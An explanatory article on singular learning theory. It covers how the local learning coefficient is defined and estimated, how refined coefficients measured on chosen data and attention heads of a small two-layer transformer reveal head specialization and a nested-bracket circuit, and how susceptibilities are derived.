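# Data-refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities: measuring which data shapes which parts of a neural network

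## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

Data-refined learning coefficients and susceptibilities are two ways of measuring which data shaped which parts of a trained neural network. Both come from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since about 2000. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how complex a solution is from the geometry around it rather than from the number of parameters. Since 2023 researchers have had a practical way to estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient (LLC), for a single trained network. In 2024 they began to build on the LLC by measuring it on chosen kinds of data and for chosen parts of a network. They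 later began to measure susceptibilities, the rates at which those parts respond when the data shifts slightly, which also build on the LLC.

### Loss and degeneracy

A neural network is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. A language model takes a stretch of text x, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives each possible next token y a probability p(y|x, w), where w stands for all the weights together. The loss on one example is −log p(y|x, w). It is zero if the network gave the true next token a probability of one, about 0.69 if it gave it one half, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The population loss is the average of this over everything that the data distribution q can produce:

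L(w) = −E_q[log p(y|x, w)]

Nobody can compute that average exactly for real text, so researchers use the empirical loss Lₙ(w), the average over a sample of n examples.

If the network has d weights, w is a point in d-dimensional space, and the loss is the height at each point. Training moves w downhill until it more or less settles at the trained weights w*.

In classical statistical models such as linear regression, any small move away from the best parameters changes the model's predictions. Statisticians call such models regular. Neural networks are not regular. For example, if a hidden unit passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Degeneracy is the presence of changes like this, which leave the loss exactly or almost the same. In the AXRP podcast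 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet calls the doubling-and-halving kind boring because it comes from the network's architecture alone. The degeneracy that matters varies across regions of weight space and reflects the different ways solutions model the data.

### Counting bits near a solution

The LLC puts a number on degeneracy. Draw a small ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w*, and let vol(t) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than t. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, give the definition in this form:

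λ(w*) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

The local learning coefficient λ measures how much the region of acceptable weights shrinks when the allowed excess loss is halved. λ is 2 if the region shrinks to a quarter of its size, and near 0 if it barely shrinks. Locating a point within a quarter of a region takes two more bits of information than locating it within the whole region, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small excess loss.

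Suppose the model has a single weight w, with w* = 0, and the excess loss is w². The acceptable weights lie between −√t and √t, an interval of length 2√t. Halving t multiplies that length by 2^(−1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2t^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The bottom of the valley is flatter, so each halving of t removes a smaller fraction of the interval. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval fills the whole ball for every t, and λ = 0.

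Steepness alone does not change λ. With an excess loss of 100w², the interval is ten times narrower at every t than with w², but it still shrinks by the same factor each time t is halved, so λ is still 1/2. The common picture of a "broad basin" is therefore a poor guide to the LLC.

When the excess loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the learning coefficient λ is the sum of the terms' coefficients (Watanabe, 2022, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*). For example, an excess loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A regular model behaves like a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2. This is the classical practice of measuring complexity by counting parameters. A regular model with 3,355,016 weights would have λ = 1,677,508 whatever solution it had learned. In a singular model, λ can differ between solutions. A solution whose loss looks locally like a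 sum of ten squares has λ = 5, and another in the same space that uses only eight of those ten directions has λ = 4.

For a product such as w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient is the smaller of the two factors' coefficients, 1/4, rather than their sum. The loss stays at its minimum along both axes, which cross at w*, and no quadratic bowl has that shape. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), the usual tool for studying loss surfaces, is zero at w* both for this loss and for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, where λ is 1/2, so it does not distinguish them. Watanabe showed that in general, near any such minimum, vol(t) behaves like c·t^λ·(log 1/t)^(m−1), where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which usually matters much less than λ.

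Two results support interpreting a low λ as a sign of simplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so merely relabeling the weights cannot make a network look simpler, as it can under many measures of flatness. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that, in tests on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, LLC estimates closely tracked how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly.

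But this simplicity is relative to an architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that has one weight between 0 and 1, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input and f₂ is a random lookup table. When the data come from the lookup table, the solution w = 0 has λ = 1/16. When they come from f₁, the solution w = 1 has λ = 1/2. The lookup table therefore counts as simpler, because w⁸ stays close to zero even when w moves some way from zero. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and suspect that the weights in real networks act more like source code than like a tuning knob, though this has not been proved.

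### Which solutions Bayesian learning favors

In Bayesian learning there is no single set of trained weights. The learner begins with a prior distribution over all weights and, after n examples, arrives at a posterior distribution that gives each w a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)). The share of the posterior that falls in a neighborhood of w* depends both on how low the loss is there and on how much room there is at that low loss. The local free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of this share, up to a constant, so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula for it, in its local version and without the smaller terms, is

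Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n

The second term comes from the volume law. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose excess loss is below about 1/n. The volume of this region is proportional to n^(−λ), which contributes λ log n when we take the negative logarithm.

Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 12. The first terms cancel, and the odds in favor of the simpler solution are roughly n² to one, or a million to one after a thousand examples. If the solutions are not equally accurate, the more accurate one eventually becomes more probable, because n grows faster than log n. For example, a solution whose loss is lower by 0.01 but whose λ is higher by 5 starts out less probable and becomes more probable at around 4,200 examples. The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner will jump from simple, rough solutions to complex,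 accurate ones as data accumulates. The formula compares solutions only by their loss on q, so two solutions that are equal by that measure may still behave differently on other inputs.

In practice, networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single w to reduce the loss on small batches of data. The theory is not exact for SGD, as *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, points out. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, and abruptly, begins to get new ones right. They find that LLC estimates made on the training data track the onset of that change in small networks that learn modular addition. The theory uses the two solutions' coefficients to rank the generalizing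 solution above the memorizing one, but it does not predict when SGD will move from one to the other, which they treat as a question for experiment.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues get around this by replacing the volume with an average. They define a probability distribution over weights near w*, the localized posterior:

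p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term in the exponent favors weights with low loss, and the second favors weights close to w*. The estimate of the LLC is then

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over this distribution − Lₙ(w*))

To see why this returns λ, we can ignore γ and write t for the excess loss. The volume of weights with excess loss below t grows like t^λ. If we weight those points by exp(−nβt), the average value of t is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. For an excess loss of w², the distribution is a bell curve and the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value of λ. The estimate is therefore based on how much the loss rises on average across perturbations that keep it fairly low. For a degenerate solution, this average rise is small because so many perturbations are harmless.

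The average still requires samples from the localized posterior. The standard tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where L_m is the loss on a random batch of m examples, ∇L_m is its gradient and ε sets the step size. The whole procedure runs as follows.

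1. Start a copy of the network at w*.
2. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss and its gradient.
3. Move the weights a little downhill, pull them back towards w* in proportion to how far they have strayed, and add noise to every weight.
4. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2, for some hundreds or thousands of steps.
5. Average the recorded losses, usually over several independent runs or "chains", subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

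The distribution depends on the sample size n and the inverse temperature β only through their product nβ, which sets how sharply it concentrates on low loss. Setting β = 2 has the same effect as counting every example twice. The default is β = 1/log n. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proved that the average loss at this temperature matches the free energy in its two leading terms, so λ can be estimated from it. On large datasets, this default makes nβ so large that sampling requires a smaller step size and very long chains. With five million examples, nβ would be about 324,000. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) used the batch size in place of n and sampled a small language model at nβ = 100/log 100, or about 22.

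The localization strength γ keeps the samples near w*. Without it, a chain could drift indefinitely along a flat direction or move to a nearby solution with lower loss, and the estimate would no longer describe w*. But too large a γ also distorts the estimate. For an excess loss of aw², the estimate is nβa/(2nβa + γ), while the true coefficient is 1/2. With nβ at about 22 and γ = 100, the value Hoogland and colleagues give in describing their two-layer model, a direction with a = 1 contributes 0.15 and one with a = 100 contributes 0.49. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, which has no effect on the true coefficient, and gentle directions count for less than they should.

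Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units, because Miki Aoyagi had already worked out their exact coefficients. The estimates agreed closely with the exact values in networks of up to 100 million weights, including when w* came from SGD instead of from theory. Exact values are not available for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons. In an image classifier, the training settings that gave higher test accuracy (higher learning rates, smaller batches, more momentum) also gave lower LLC estimates, even where the training loss had fallen to zero in every case. This is good evidence that the method correctly orders estimates made with the same estimation settings, but much weaker evidence that any single estimate is accurate. Sampling errors and checkpoints that are not true minima can also make individual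 estimates less accurate.

### The transformer that the experiments share

Several of the experiments to come use the same small language model, which Hoogland and colleagues trained. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, but has only two layers and 3,355,016 weights. It processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 5,000. Hoogland and colleagues trained it on about five billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes web pages, legal documents and computer code. Training took 50,000 steps and around six hours on one GPU. Wang and colleagues later used the model for measurements on single parts of a network. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced susceptibilities, also used it in *Structural Inference*.

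Apart from the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back, the model consists almost entirely of attention heads, eight in each layer. At each position in the text, a head gives every earlier token some amount of attention and carries information to that position from the tokens that get the most. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 0:1 means head 1 of the first layer and 1:6 means head 6 of the second.

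The best-understood of these are the induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a text has contained a token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B. In an article that has already mentioned "Marta Kowalska", an induction head makes "Kowalska" likely after the next "Marta". This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the second A start out with no information in common. A previous-token head in the first layer links them by recording at B's position that A came just before it. When A recurs, the induction head in the second layer finds the position with this record and copies B. In the shared model, heads 0:1 and 0:4 are the previous-token heads, and 1:6 and 1:7 are the induction heads.

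This account is a fairly good simplification. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication in which Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of such heads with idealized rules, in two-layer models of the same kind. A rule of "attend to the previous token" prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a rule close to the one above prevented about 65% of the increase, and a refinement that also matched pairs of tokens prevented a further 10%.

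Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training and looked for plateaus in the curve, where it briefly stops rising or falling. They used these plateaus to divide the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. After setting these boundaries, they looked for what had changed in the network during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone (bigrams) |
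| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens; begins to use word order |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; predictions improve markedly with more context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Most of these changes are hard to see in the loss curve, so the match between the plateaus and the formation of particular heads counts in the LLC's favor. Training runs from other random starting points gave similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that this match in timing shows that changes in degeneracy cause the new structures, or the reverse, and it does not. They also could not explain LM3, where the network becomes simpler as measured by the LLC while a new mechanism is forming.

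### One network, many coefficients

The estimates behind those stages all used text from the Pile, but the LLC can be defined for any loss. A loss is an average over some distribution of data, so the same weights can have different LLCs on different data. Suppose a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has learned the correct answer, w* = (0, 0), for a task where the output should always be zero. If both inputs vary independently around zero, the excess loss has the form aw₁² + bw₂², and λ = 1. If x₂ is always zero in the data, the second weight has no effect, the excess loss is aw₁², and λ = 1/2.

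The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution as well as the network. Lau and colleagues contrast this with regular models, where the coefficient is d/2 for every distribution. Watanabe considers the dependence a practical obstacle, because in statistics the true distribution is unknown and so the coefficient can't be looked up. But the dependence is useful for studying what a network has learned from which data, because we can hold the weights fixed and vary the distribution.

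## Learning coefficients measured on chosen data

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues developed a method based on this dependence. They replaced the training distribution q with a chosen probe distribution q′, and varied one part of the network while holding the rest fixed. They call the resulting number the refined LLC. It estimates, for example, how much information a single attention head contains about computer code, simple phrases, or the training text as a whole.

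### Changing the data and freezing most of the weights

Split the weights into a component V and all the others, U, and write the trained weights as w* = (u*, v*). If U stays at u*, the loss on q′ depends on v alone. Let vol(t; V, q′) be the volume of the settings of v, in a small ball around v*, whose loss on q′ exceeds the loss at v* by less than t. The refined LLC is then

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2; V, q′) / vol(t; V, q′)] as t → 0

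This definition extends the LLC by allowing fewer weights and different data. It gives the weight-refined LLC when V is one component and q′ = q, the data-refined LLC when V is the whole network and q′ differs from q, and the ordinary LLC when V is the whole network and q′ = q.

For example, in the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the second weight taken alone has a learning coefficient of 1/2 if both inputs vary and 0 if x₂ is always zero.

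The coefficients of the parts do not in general add up to the coefficient of the whole. Suppose two weights have the same effect, so that the excess loss is (w₁ + w₂)². Each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed at zero, and the pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. If the excess loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, the pair has λ = 1/4, but each weight alone has λ = 0, because the excess loss stays at zero as long as the other weight is zero. A head's coefficient therefore describes that head with every other head held fixed, and cannot be read as the head's share of a total.

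To estimate the coefficient, the experimenter changes the SGLD procedure to update only the weights in V and to draw every batch from q′, both for the gradients that guide the sampling and for the losses that are averaged. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 200, a step size of 0.001 and four chains of 200 draws each, and they kept all the draws, including the earliest. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 3 means that the loss on q′ was on average 0.1 higher at the sampled weights than at w*.

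They applied this to checkpoints from the whole training run of the shared two-layer model and mostly compared the resulting curves. The method assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss on q′, which is hard to check. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue theoretically that estimates can be stable even when w* is not a strict minimum, because at a finite nβ the estimates depend only on the stronger patterns in the data.

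### Sixteen heads on the Pile

Before changing the data, Wang and colleagues measured each head's learning coefficient on the Pile. To interpret the results, they independently studied what each head does using ablation, which means disabling part of a network and seeing what gets worse. They mostly used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset, so that the head no longer responds to the particular text. For each head, they searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most under ablation. They sorted these tokens automatically by the kind of pattern each one completes, then read examples, including some that fitted no category.

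Most of the heads process multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps between them. Examples include "Chamber of Commerce" and "prevent ... from". Matching brackets are a special case.

| Heads | Type | Tokens that depend on them most |
|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Repeats of earlier sequences, especially names and dates |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Various phrases; its role is unclear |
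| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | Common phrases |
| 0:7 | Multigram | Brackets and quotation marks, often nested |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | Common phrases, such as prices, dates and news wording |
| 1:3 | Multigram | Split constructions, such as "neither ... nor" |
| 1:5 | Multigram | Closing brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Repeats of earlier sequences |

The heads' weight-refined curves start out alike and then diverge. Heads of the same type have curves of similar size and shape, with turning points at similar times. A standard clustering algorithm put the two induction heads in one group and the six second-layer multigram heads in another. At the end of training, coefficients tended to be higher for multigram heads that had memorized more distinct sequences, and lower for induction and bracket heads, whose behavior follows a short rule.

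We would expect this of a quantity that counts bits. Jesse Hoogland, a co-author, mentioned a similar result to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob varied the size of the task a network had to memorize and found that it correlated cleanly with the learning coefficient.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups of heads by looking at the curves, and they report that the usual scores for clustering quality did not work well with only eight heads per layer. They gave the clustering algorithm each head's curve on code together with its curve on the Pile. When they asked for four groups in the second layer, the algorithm paired 1:3 with 1:5, which agrees with the ablations. But it also separated 1:1 and 1:2 from 1:0 and 1:4, and the ablations gave no obvious reason for that.

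### Code and the two induction heads

A head's coefficient on the Pile reflects all the patterns that the head helps to predict there, so its coefficient on code alone should reflect only the patterns that occur in code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that the second-layer multigram heads would have lower coefficients on code, because many of the phrases these heads have memorized are rare in programs. They also predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients, because programs constantly repeat variable names and bits of syntax. Both predictions held when they measured the heads on a public collection of code from GitHub.

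The measurement on code also separated the two induction heads. At the end of training, 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly identical coefficients on the Pile, so that measurement alone might have led us to take them for duplicates. On code, 1:6 had a significantly higher coefficient. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 had specialized further, in the kinds of repetition common in code, and checked this against the ablations. When they ablated 1:6, the tokens whose loss rose most tended to involve punctuation, special characters and other syntax, more so than when they ablated 1:7.

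Ablation does not use SGLD or the localized posterior, so this result is independent evidence for the specialization. But it comes from reading selected examples. Comparing how much each ablation raises the loss on code and on ordinary prose would be a stronger test.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that code may have significantly influenced head 1:6 during training. Neither the coefficients nor the ablations test this causal claim, since a head that is useful for code could have developed from repetition in other kinds of text. Testing it would require training a model on less code and checking whether a head like 1:6 still formed, but all the two-layer models in the paper had the same training data.

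The higher values for the induction heads also need care, because the exact coefficient could not rise like this if code were part of the training mixture and w* were a minimum on every part. Suppose code makes up a tenth of the mixture. Any change to a head that raises the mixture loss by less than t then raises the code loss by at most 10t, so the acceptable region for the mixture at t lies inside the acceptable region for code at 10t. The factor of ten does not affect λ, so λ on code can be at most as high as λ on the mixture.

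The estimates can still rise, because they also depend on steepness. For a direction with excess loss aw², the estimate at these settings is 30a/(60a + 200). Suppose the relevant pattern is ten times as common in code as in the Pile, so that a = 1 on the Pile and a = 10 on code. The estimate is then 0.12 on the Pile and 0.38 on code, although the exact coefficient is 1/2 on both. This fits Chen and Murfet's account, in which nβ sets how fine a pattern the estimate can pick up. The estimate therefore probably rises on code because induction matters more often there. That is still evidence of specialization, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the degeneracy differs between the two datasets.

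The code curves, measured throughout training, also show when the two induction heads form. The curve for 1:7 peaks several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. To check this timing, Wang and colleagues used a score from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th, so it falls as a model gets better at using earlier parts of the text.

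When 1:7 is ablated, any fall in the score has to come from other heads, most likely 1:6. The score fell at the time of 1:6's peak when 1:7 was ablated, and at the time of 1:7's peak when 1:6 was ablated. When the weights of both heads were allowed to vary together, the joint curve on code peaked as the fall in the intact model ended. These are matches in timing, but there are three of them, at different points in training, and the ablations isolate each head's contribution. The evidence that the two heads form at different times is therefore stronger than the evidence for what 1:6 specializes in.

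### A one-layer model as the source of the answers

A probe distribution does not have to be a collection of documents. A trained language model also defines a distribution, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. Wang and colleagues used a one-layer transformer in this way. They replaced the true next token at each position with the one-layer model's whole prediction, M, and measured how far the two-layer model's prediction, p, was from it. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

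D(M‖p) = Σ_y M(y|x) log[M(y|x) / p(y|x, w)]

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If M gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and p gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. The loss is the average divergence over positions and texts.

We could instead draw next tokens from M and compute the ordinary loss on them. On average, that loss would differ from the KL divergence only by the entropy of M, which does not depend on w and so cancels when the estimator subtracts the loss at w*. The KL version gives the same coefficient without the noise of drawing tokens, and Wang and colleagues chose it for computational reasons.

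They chose a one-layer model because it cannot form the induction circuit, which takes two layers, and so has to rely mostly on bigrams and simple multigrams. A head's coefficient on this target therefore reflects how much the head contributes to predictions of that simple kind. The same method works for the whole network, where the curve highlights the stage in which the two-layer model learns bigrams when measured against a model with no attention layers, which sees only the current token, and the multigram stage when measured against the one-layer model.

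Early in training, the heads' curves on the one-layer target were similar to their curves on the Pile. The curves began to diverge around stage LM3 (6,500 to 8,500 steps), when every head's coefficient on the one-layer target fell relative to its coefficient on the Pile. Most of the largest relative falls can be explained by heads taking on new roles. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads all help to predict simple multigrams at 8,500 steps, and have taken on other roles by the end of training.

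But the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads were also among those that fell furthest. This was unexpected, because the ablations indicated that these heads are mainly involved in multigrams throughout training. Their coefficients on the one-layer target began to fall during LM3, while those of the second-layer heads were still rising. The coefficients of the second-layer multigram heads began to fall only in LM5, and much less steeply.

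Wang and colleagues are wary of calling this decline forgetting because it is unclear what the word means here. They hypothesized that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple multigrams to supplying the second layer with information for more complex ones.

### A circuit for nested brackets

The ablations supported the idea that simple multigrams moved from one layer to the other. At 8,500 steps, head 0:7 helped complete words that span several tokens, such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end of training no such words were among the tokens that depended on it most. It was also involved at first in completing comparisons such as "more ... than", a role that the second-layer head 1:1 later took over. At 8,500 steps, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0, which had shown no involvement earlier, had taken over these phrases,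 and 0:0 predicted "ago" only as the ending of words like "Santiago".

Meanwhile, 0:7 had come to affect the same kinds of tokens as 1:5, the head that closes brackets. Among the tokens that depended most on each head, the automatic sorting recognized bracket patterns in 98% for 1:5 but only 23.4% for 0:7, although many of the rest looked like brackets on a closer reading. Head 1:5 attends mainly to the opening bracket it has to match, while 0:7 attends more diffusely. That would fit a supporting role for 0:7, but it does not show that 1:5 uses anything the first-layer heads provide.

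Wang and colleagues tested for that using path patching, which isolates the effect of one part of a network on another.

1. Run the network on a text with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the network on the same text with nothing ablated, but put the saved output in place of what 1:5 would have produced.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact network.

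In the second run, the first-layer heads still do everything else they normally do, so any increase in loss must come from removing what 1:5 would have received from them.

They did this with artificial sentences containing parentheses. Ablating 1:5 itself raised the loss sharply. Path patching raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. On brackets without nesting, path patching made predictions somewhat worse during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. This difference makes sense, because to close a single bracket, a head only has to find the one that opened. After "(see the list [page 4]", it also has to take into account that the square bracket is already closed and only the round one is still open.

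Wang and colleagues also looked for the connection in the weights. Each attention head has a matrix that determines what it writes for later layers, W_OV, and another that determines how it matches one position with another, W_QK. The K-composition score of an earlier head with a later one is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head, W_QK to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head chooses where to attend on the basis of what the earlier head writes.

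During LM4, the scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads began to rise after an earlier fall. Each first-layer head's scores with all the second-layer multigram heads moved almost in step. Over the same period, the scores between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

Wang and colleagues call this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit. As far as they know, nobody had previously found a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. A fall in one set of refined LLC curves led them to the first-layer heads, and path patching showed that 1:5 depends on those heads. Hoogland described the work to Filan in much the same way, and added that the team still did not fully understand the model.

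The direct test also covers only one second-layer head and one type of pattern. The evidence for a wider circuit, in which all the second-layer multigram heads draw on the first layer, is the composition scores and the examples of multigrams that moved.

### The whole network on different kinds of text

Wang and colleagues also measured data-refined LLCs for the network as a whole. They used four groups of datasets:

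- general text: the Pile, Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories
- abstracts of scientific papers in mathematics, physics, computer science and economics
- text in various human languages that use the Latin alphabet, since the model's small vocabulary handles other scripts badly
- code in various programming languages

Except for code, the curves had roughly the same shape as the Pile curve, shifted up or down, and showed the stages of training that Hoogland and colleagues had found on the Pile. On the scientific abstracts, the estimates were highest for mathematics, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Wang and colleagues write that this order did not surprise them, but intuition about which subjects are complex is weak evidence that the measurement is right.

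The differences in shape were mostly small. On the Pile, the estimate rose by about 49 over the first two stages and then fell by only 1.57 during LM3. On the scientific abstracts, the fall was more pronounced and continued into LM4. On TinyStories and text in other languages, the fall flattened out, and on most of the remaining datasets it came slightly earlier, at 5,500 to 8,000 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the changes in timing came from their estimation settings rather than the datasets, since they had raised nβ from 23 to 30.

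The curve for code was different because it made the stage in which the induction circuit forms more pronounced. This agrees with the induction heads' higher coefficients on code. But a curve for the whole network can't show which heads are responsible, or which heads matter more or less on code. The most specific findings came from choosing both the component and the data.

### Curvature and ablation as alternatives

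Estimating an LLC requires careful tuning, so a simpler measurement that finds the same things would be useful. Wang and colleagues tried the trace of the Hessian H, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. The shared model's full Hessian would have about 11 trillion entries, but the trace can be estimated without computing them all. If v is a random list of +1s and −1s, vᵀHv equals the trace on average, and standard software can compute the product Hv directly. They restricted the trace to single heads and changed the data, as they had for the LLC.

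On the Pile, the trace showed some of the same structure. It changed at the end of LM1 and at the end of LM3, but not between LM2 and LM3, and it kept rising after LM4, when the LLC mostly levels off. It separated the previous-token and current-token heads from the others. The groups were less clear in the second layer, where head 1:6 could be grouped equally well with the multigram heads or with 1:7.

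The agreement is some evidence for the estimates, because the two methods are unlikely to share the same errors. The trace uses second derivatives at w* alone, while SGLD uses first derivatives at many points around it. But on code, the trace was very noisy and added nothing to the results on the Pile. Wang and colleagues call the comparison on code inconclusive, because some earlier runs with less computation had been less noisy.

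They also tried the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. In theory, half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC, but no estimated curvature is exactly zero, so measuring the rank requires choosing a threshold. Two ways of choosing it gave different curves, and neither clearly matched the stages. Hoogland and colleagues similarly found that, for a transformer they trained on regression problems, Hessian statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did.

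Besides mean ablation, Wang and colleagues tried setting a head's output to zero and resampling ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different text. At the end of training, resampling ablation and the Hessian trace each ranked the heads in almost the same order as the weight-refined LLC did. Resampling ablation is therefore a good alternative for simply ranking the heads in a finished model, and it generally takes less computation than the LLC.

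The two methods differed more over the course of training. Ablation singled out head 0:0 as unusual for much of the run. It probably was, since at 8,500 steps it spread its attention over the spaces in the text. The refined LLC gave more indication that 0:0 would become an ordinary multigram head, and it distinguished 1:6 and the current-token head 0:5 more clearly. Wang and colleagues consider the methods complementary because ablation changes a head's output, while the LLC estimate changes its weights.

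An experimenter can also measure the effect of an ablation on any text, as Wang and colleagues did with the artificial sentences, so these comparisons do not show that choosing the data is an advantage unique to the LLC. The stronger argument for the refined LLC is that it led them to ask how the two induction heads differ and how the role of the first-layer multigram heads changes, which they had not thought to ask with ablation.

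### Three more training runs

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same architecture and data but different random starting points. The heads' curves were very similar across models. Every model developed a current-token head, at least one previous-token head and at least one induction head, and the remaining heads all appeared to be multigram heads. When they sorted the new models' heads using groups fitted to the original model's curves, most heads were placed correctly. In the first layer, however, one model's previous-token head was grouped with its current-token head, and another model's current-token head did not stand out.

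Some of the new models had no LM3 stage, meaning that the whole-network LLC never fell at that point. Even in those models, the coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. This decline is therefore more reproducible than the dip in the whole-network LLC, and a researcher who measured only the latter would have missed it in those runs.

The pairing of the induction heads was less consistent. Two of the four models, counting the original, developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two developed only one of each. A model with one induction head cannot divide the work between two, so this architecture and training data do not always produce a split like the one between 1:6 and 1:7.

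## Susceptibilities: the response to a small change in the data

A susceptibility is the initial rate at which some property of the network changes as we mix a little new data into the old. Researchers can calculate it from samples drawn on the old data alone, whereas estimating a refined LLC on new data requires sampling on that data.

### Mixing in a little new data

For h between 0 and 1, mix the training distribution q with a probe distribution q′, such as code from GitHub:

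q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

At h = 0.1, nine texts in ten come from q and one comes from q′. The loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions. If L is the loss on q and L′ the loss on q′, the loss on the mixture is

L^h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL = L′ − L

The localized posterior favors weights with low loss, so it shifts as h grows. An observable φ is any quantity that we can compute from the weights, and ⟨φ⟩_h is its average over the localized posterior for L^h. The susceptibility of φ to the shift from q towards q′ is

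χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh at h = 0

Dividing by nβ is a convention that simplifies the next formula.

This definition seems to require a new round of sampling for every mixture. To see why it does not, write the average as a ratio of two integrals, with π(w) standing for the factor that keeps the weights near w*:

⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw / ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw

Differentiating an exponential with respect to h multiplies it by −nβΔL. At h = 0, the numerator therefore contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ to the derivative, and the denominator contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Adding these and dividing by nβ gives

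χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average on the right-hand side is taken over the posterior at h = 0, which depends only on the training distribution. An experimenter can therefore sample weights around w* using the original training data, run each sampled network on text from q′, and record whether φ tends to be high or low when the loss on q′ is high relative to the loss on q. This doesn't require training a network on the mixture or sampling from the mixture's posterior.

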